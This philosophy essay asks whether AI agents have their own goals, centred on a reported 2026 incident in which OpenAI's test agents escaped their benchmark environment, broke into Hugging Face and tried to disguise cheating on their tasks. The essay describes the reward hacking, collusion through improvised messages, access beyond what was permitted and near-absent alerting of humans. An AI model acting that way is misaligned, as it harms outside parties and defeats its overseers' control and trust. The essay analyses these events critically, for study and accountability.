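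The law wouldn't settle the matter either. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose treating AI systems as "non-personal agents" whose conduct the law attributes to identifiable people or companies. They rely partly on respondeat superior, the doctrine that makes an employer liable for what an employee does in the course of her job. But that doctrine was developed for human employees, who have purposes of their own. If either worker loses the hospital's records, the hospital may be liable, but we can't infer from that what the worker was pursuing. Gervais and Nay also keep such questions separate, distinguishing legal status from attribution and suggesting factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose.

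### Building the missing parts

Engineers could try to supply what the coding agent lacks. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that a future AI system would be a genuine digital agent if it had five features:

- a drive to protect its own continued operation
- the ability to start activities by itself
- beliefs, intentions and dispositions that persist over time
- the ability to recognise reasons and regulate its behaviour accordingly
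- a stable personality

These are functional criteria, so they concern what the system can do and not how it came to do it. *Against Coercion* is deliberately neutral between theories of free will and of personal identity, and takes its criteria from widely accepted conditions on free agency.

Suppose the coding agent's developers added all five features because customers prefer agents that recover from crashes and remember last week's work. *Against Coercion* would then count it as a genuine agent. Shea could still say that its drive to keep operating, like its other goals, was there to serve the customers. Cochrane would ask whether it cared about continuing to operate, and a programmed drive would probably not persuade him that it did. They disagree about whether the right organisation is enough for agency or must also have the right source, and adding more features wouldn't resolve that.

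I think where a goal came from matters for whose goal it is, though perhaps less for other questions. For example, if the upgraded agent could suffer when its work went badly, it would be odd to disregard that suffering just because a developer had wanted the agent to have the drive.

Shea concludes that because we can recognise the path by which a system comes to have purposes of its own, we can choose other paths and build increasingly powerful AI systems as tools, leaving living things as the only source of purpose. But the worms' author never decided to create anything with a purpose. Developers who wanted to follow Shea's advice would therefore have to avoid building in drives and also stop agents from copying themselves and competing to stay in operation, since selection among the copies could give them purposes that no one intended.

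## The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 and whose goal it served

Even if current AI agents serve only imposed purposes, as Shea thinks, they can do things that nobody who built or used them wanted. In July 2026, without being told to, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, OpenAI connected them to the break-in.

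Two reports appeared on 26 August. One was OpenAI's technical report on the attack and its causes. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, was an independent account by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who worked for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may be too charitable.

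### What the agents had to do

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, to learn the models' full abilities. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions ruled out other methods. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

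Many of the tasks were impossible, though nobody had intended this. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% can't be done as instructed, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to leave messages for one another. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

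Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the program. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't check their transcripts. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the grader would check them and fail any agent that had got the flag the wrong way. They spent the next few days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate, and they entered Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the grader worked.

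### The task, the subgoals and what is left over

The agents were apparently trying to pass a grader that was stricter than the real one and didn't exist, which wasn't quite the task they had been given. OpenAI wanted to measure their ability. It told them to obtain a flag in a particular way, though its grader would have accepted any correct flag. The agents ignored the instructions about method but still tried to succeed.

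Most of what they did next makes sense as a subgoal of passing. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classifier label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when new agents were joining fastest. An agent could have several motives, and the researchers had no time to check the labels carefully.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
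| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the program they had to attack reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Access to Hugging Face also looks like a subgoal. One agent that had coordinated much of the earlier cheating hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have stopped running instead.

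Helping other agents is harder to explain as a way of completing the task. Some agents ran experiments that could reveal something about the grader only after their own run had ended, so only other agents could benefit. Other agents risked making their own task unwinnable. Messages about these experiments include words such as "sacrifice" and "permadeath".

Many of the volunteers had little to lose, though, because they thought the grader would fail them anyway for having the correct flag in their transcripts. One with a very large budget left hesitated, then agreed, reasoning that "Our own utility maybe already near zero." The agent that first proposed this kind of experiment dropped a riskier version minutes before submitting its answer. It had estimated a risk of more than 10% to its own task and expected almost no benefit. Cotra says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* that it "chickened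 out". These decisions fit agents that put passing their own tasks first and helped others when doing so risked little.

But this doesn't cover everything. Cotra also describes an agent that solved its own task legitimately and then confirmed to the others that their shortcut gave the right answer. Wijk and colleagues found agents freely sharing discoveries with no clear benefit to their own tasks, and didn't notice any trying to use the others' work without contributing.

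Training probably explains much of this. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and some also learned during training to use improvised channels, which training then reinforced. Training had also rewarded cheating. One agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original obtained the original, copied it and earned a reward. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that training for success instils goals at several levels: succeeding at the current task, doing the kinds of things that worked before, and gaining capabilities that help with tasks in general. The 66 agents with a general interest in infrastructure and credentials fit the last of these quite well.

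An aim could also come from another agent. Wijk and colleagues point out that agents may have taken requests from their peers as instructions, and OpenAI now says one cause of the incident was that agents adopted one another's goals, according to *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*. An aim acquired this way is harder to trace, but it still isn't the agent's own, because the agent is following someone else's instruction.

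### Explaining the break-in by a false belief

Popular accounts went much further than the two reports. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) described three "secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. Marcus (2026) objected strongly in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, as did the neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Marcus quotes. *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* places the civilisation story at one end of the dispute and, at the other, sceptics who see an ordinary security failure caused by badly isolated software and an irresponsible test.

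We can reject talk of civilisations and still ask whether the agents had beliefs and goals. The philosopher Raphaël Millière defends saying that they did, because this describes their behaviour concisely and yields testable predictions. For example, it predicts that the agents would have stopped if they had known the truth about the grader.

A single explanation, that the agents wanted to pass and thought the grader would read their transcripts, connects the attack on Hugging Face, the attempts to alter their own records, and the experiments on the grader. It also explains why some agents warned newcomers not to look at the correct answer to their own task, which would otherwise be strange behavior for a cheat.

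The argument is especially strong because the belief was false. We can explain what a thermostat does without mentioning beliefs, because it reacts to the temperature its sensor registers. But the agents went to enormous trouble over a check that didn't exist, and even a complete description of OpenAI's grader wouldn't explain why. The explanation has to mention how the agents represented the grader. Someone could call that representation a pattern in a neural network rather than a belief, but it would still play much of the role that beliefs play in the standard theory of action.

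### Salvaggio's objection to "radical intentionalism"

In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, Salvaggio (2026) says that the AI industry talks about its models as if the intentional stance were the only explanation worth pursuing, which he calls "radical intentionalism". He often finds it useful to take that stance and ask what a model is trying to do, but he wants people to use the design stance as well, to explain where the "trying" came from.

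His best argument is that an explanation in terms of beliefs and wants doesn't cover why the model would work for days on an impossible task, or why the test had its safeguards removed and a way out that nobody had closed. OpenAI's choices and oversights produced those conditions, which also predict behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. That tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and system prompt of a public product.

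Salvaggio also warns that language leads us to imagine someone behind it. A model trained on human writing will produce words like "sacrifice" in a suitable situation, and a reader will imagine a hero behind them. This is a good reason to give little weight to the agents' vocabulary. It is a weaker objection to the explanation that the agents acted on a false belief, because that explanation rests on what they did over several days as well as on what they wrote.

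He is less convincing when he says that the industry rejects the design stance outright. OpenAI's report devotes many pages to impossible tasks, rewards that reinforced cheating, and missing safeguards. The design stance is also incomplete. Nobody could have predicted that OpenAI's agents would look for information about grading at Hugging Face just from knowing that the model was trained to be persistent. We also need to know what the agents took the obstacle to be. Millière's explanation and Salvaggio's are therefore compatible, unless someone insists that one makes the other unnecessary.

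Salvaggio's political worry still applies. He argues that if everyone discusses what the model wanted, accountability moves from the people who designed the machine to the machine.

### An assigned goal by any available means

Other commentators accept that the agents were pursuing a goal but deny that it was theirs. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects to the word "rogue" because the system did what it was asked. OpenAI similarly calls the behaviour "reward hacking", which means earning a reward in a way the task's designers didn't intend.

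Fernández-Macías (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument in *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, where he defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals. The agents had internet access for days and used it only to work on an exam, going to extraordinary lengths for an absurd assignment. He argues that real agents would have questioned the assignment and tried to get free.

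This is strong evidence about what the agents were trying to achieve. It is weaker as a test of agency, because using it this way assumes that a system with ends of its own would want freedom. A chess fanatic locked in a room with a chess problem might work on the problem instead of trying to get out. The agents also didn't simply do as they were told, since their instructions ruled out what they did.

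Fernández-Macías also proposes, as a test, that an agent must be able to refuse an order because of its own values or interests. People sometimes carry out absurd or harmful orders, but they have to overcome something in themselves to do it. He thinks AI systems have nothing to overcome, because they have no ends of their own that could conflict with the assigned goal.

Some of the record counts a little against his view. One agent judged the attack to be malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed, on ethical grounds, a plan to email a stranger for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. He replies that the same models refused in some runs and joined in others, which suggests only statistical variation. But people also give in to temptation on some days and not others, and we don't conclude that they have no values. One agent at least appeared to overcome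 a scruple when it wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Still, the agents' scruples had little effect. Of 533 agents already exchanging messages when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none did. The scruples presumably also came from training, in which case OpenAI had produced both of the conflicting tendencies, but only one deliberately.

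### Beliefs and preferences that explain action

The record supports this criterion better than any other. The agents' false belief about the grader and their preference for passing explain a lot of behaviour that took considerable effort, and some agents explicitly weighed probabilities before acting.

The evidence doesn't prove that the agents' beliefs and preferences caused their behaviour. Their written reasoning may be incomplete or misleading, and nobody has reported rerunning the attack with one thing changed. Wijk and colleagues couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and closed it to researchers. A proper test would require OpenAI to restore the model in a much safer setting. GPT-5.6 Sol is a possible substitute, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents.

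Three simple reruns would separate the most plausible preferences:

| What changes | If the agent wants only its own pass | If it also wants others to pass | If it wants access for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns that the grader checks only the flag | Submits the flag | Tells the others, then submits | Keeps seeking access |
| It learns that it has already passed | Stops | Keeps helping | Keeps seeking access |
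| Every task is possible as instructed | Does the task | Does the task and perhaps helps | Seeks access anyway |

The first row contains Millière's prediction. The second would be a better test of the apparent altruism, because an agent that has already passed has no selfish reason to stay. These tests work only if the agent believes what the experimenters tell it, because an agent that suspects a trick may carry on regardless of its goals.

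Researchers could also look inside the model for a representation of "the grader will read my transcript", then weaken it and see whether the agent still tries to disguise its cheating. Gilg and colleagues' work on Gemma's preferences shows that such an intervention can change a model's choices. The experiment would be much harder to run on an agent that acts for days.

### Coherence over time

The agents pursued one broad aim for several days. When the agent that had started the main message board was running out of budget, it passed its notes to a newly arrived agent with the same task and far more budget, which then organised the work of hundreds of others. The aim outlasted individual runs, much as a file of notes can carry a coding agent's goal from one session to the next.

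The agents also overwrote one another's work, ignored requests to wait and crashed their own runs. Many joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason, so their methods drifted further from the instructions while their goal stayed fairly stable.

On balance, the record supports coherence in what the agents pursued. It provides much less evidence of how steadily they traded one goal off against another, which is the subject of Shea's argument for coherence. An agent that put its own pass first should accept a 1% risk to its task more readily than a 10% risk, whatever the wording of the request. Reruns could vary the size of the risk, the number of agents who would benefit, and the wording. If the largest risk the agent would accept changed with the wording, there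 would be less reason to attribute a settled preference to it.

### Norms of the system's own

The message board soon had rules that nobody at OpenAI had written. An agent could put a hold on a shared resource, and others could veto a risky plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages.

On the enactive account, though, a system's norms have to come from what it needs to keep itself going, and the record suggests that the individual agents' norms did not. The rules helped them pass a test, but passing did not keep them running. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer or used up its budget, whether or not it had succeeded, and several agents agreed to end their runs early.

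The practice of leaving messages is a slightly better candidate than any single agent. Messages drew in more agents, who left more messages. OpenAI unknowingly wiped an earlier board on 6 July when it replaced the service that the agents were using, and a new one appeared two days later. This resembles the self-sustaining habits that some enactive researchers have simulated. But the practice also depended on OpenAI launching thousands of agents whose training had rewarded such behaviour. Researchers could test this by giving new agents tasks they could easily do alone. If agents kept up the practice and worked to preserve it when it no longer helped any of them pass, it would look more like something with a norm of its own.

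### Ownership of purpose

The reports contain no clear sign that the agents had a purpose of their own. Passing the test mattered because OpenAI had set it. Where helping others and acquiring access weren't subgoals of passing, they probably came from training. OpenAI didn't want the agents to cheat, but a goal can be unwanted without being the system's own, as with the CoinRun agent. Shea would presumably say that the purposes were imposed, and Cochrane that the subgoals had no meaning apart from human aims.

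The incident is a poor test of this, however, because every agent had an assignment throughout. An agent with some other purpose might also have had reason to pass. Researchers could cancel the task halfway through, as in the hospital records example, and leave the agent running in a sealed copy of the environment. If it kept gathering access, they would need to find out whether this was just a habit from training.

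They would need the model's training history for that. OpenAI has already found that unauthorised information sharing between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the main model. Saved versions of the model from different stages could show whether its inclination to help peers rose along with the rewards for doing so. Even a complete history wouldn't satisfy everyone, since philosophers disagree about which histories make a goal one's own, but they would at least know which history they were arguing about.

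### Who is responsible

Courts have to rule on cases before that argument is settled. On 4 August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose browser includes an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, the court held that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the website. It lifted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity.

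The law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court had to decide whether that word covers an AI assistant. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* quotes the court as saying that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court consulted a dictionary and a statutory definition that includes companies and partnerships, so it did not need to ask whether the assistant has beliefs or purposes. Similarly, a judge can count a company as "whoever" because Congress included companies in the definition, without deciding whether companies are group agents.

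Courts can generally assign liability in this way because they ask who was in control, what that person knew and what precautions they took. If a dog bites a postman, its owner may have to pay, whatever the dog wanted, and the owner of a garden wall that falls on him may have to pay even though a wall has no goals.

The ruling doesn't settle who accessed Hugging Face, because Amazon's customers had asked the assistant to shop on Amazon, whereas nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face. If a tool can't access a computer, the obvious candidate is the company that ran it, but the statute requires intention, and neither report suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the court observed that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on how to allocate responsibility for AI agents. Hugging Face might do better with a claim that requires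 only carelessness.

OpenAI's report contains a lot of evidence relevant to carelessness. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July investigators found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the main message board appeared the next day. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

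A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have since opened inquiries. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, worry that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour will supply OpenAI with a defence. They want the inquiries to examine the environment's design and management's decisions. Investigators can find out who approved the restart on 7 July, and what those people knew, without deciding whether the agents had goals of their own.
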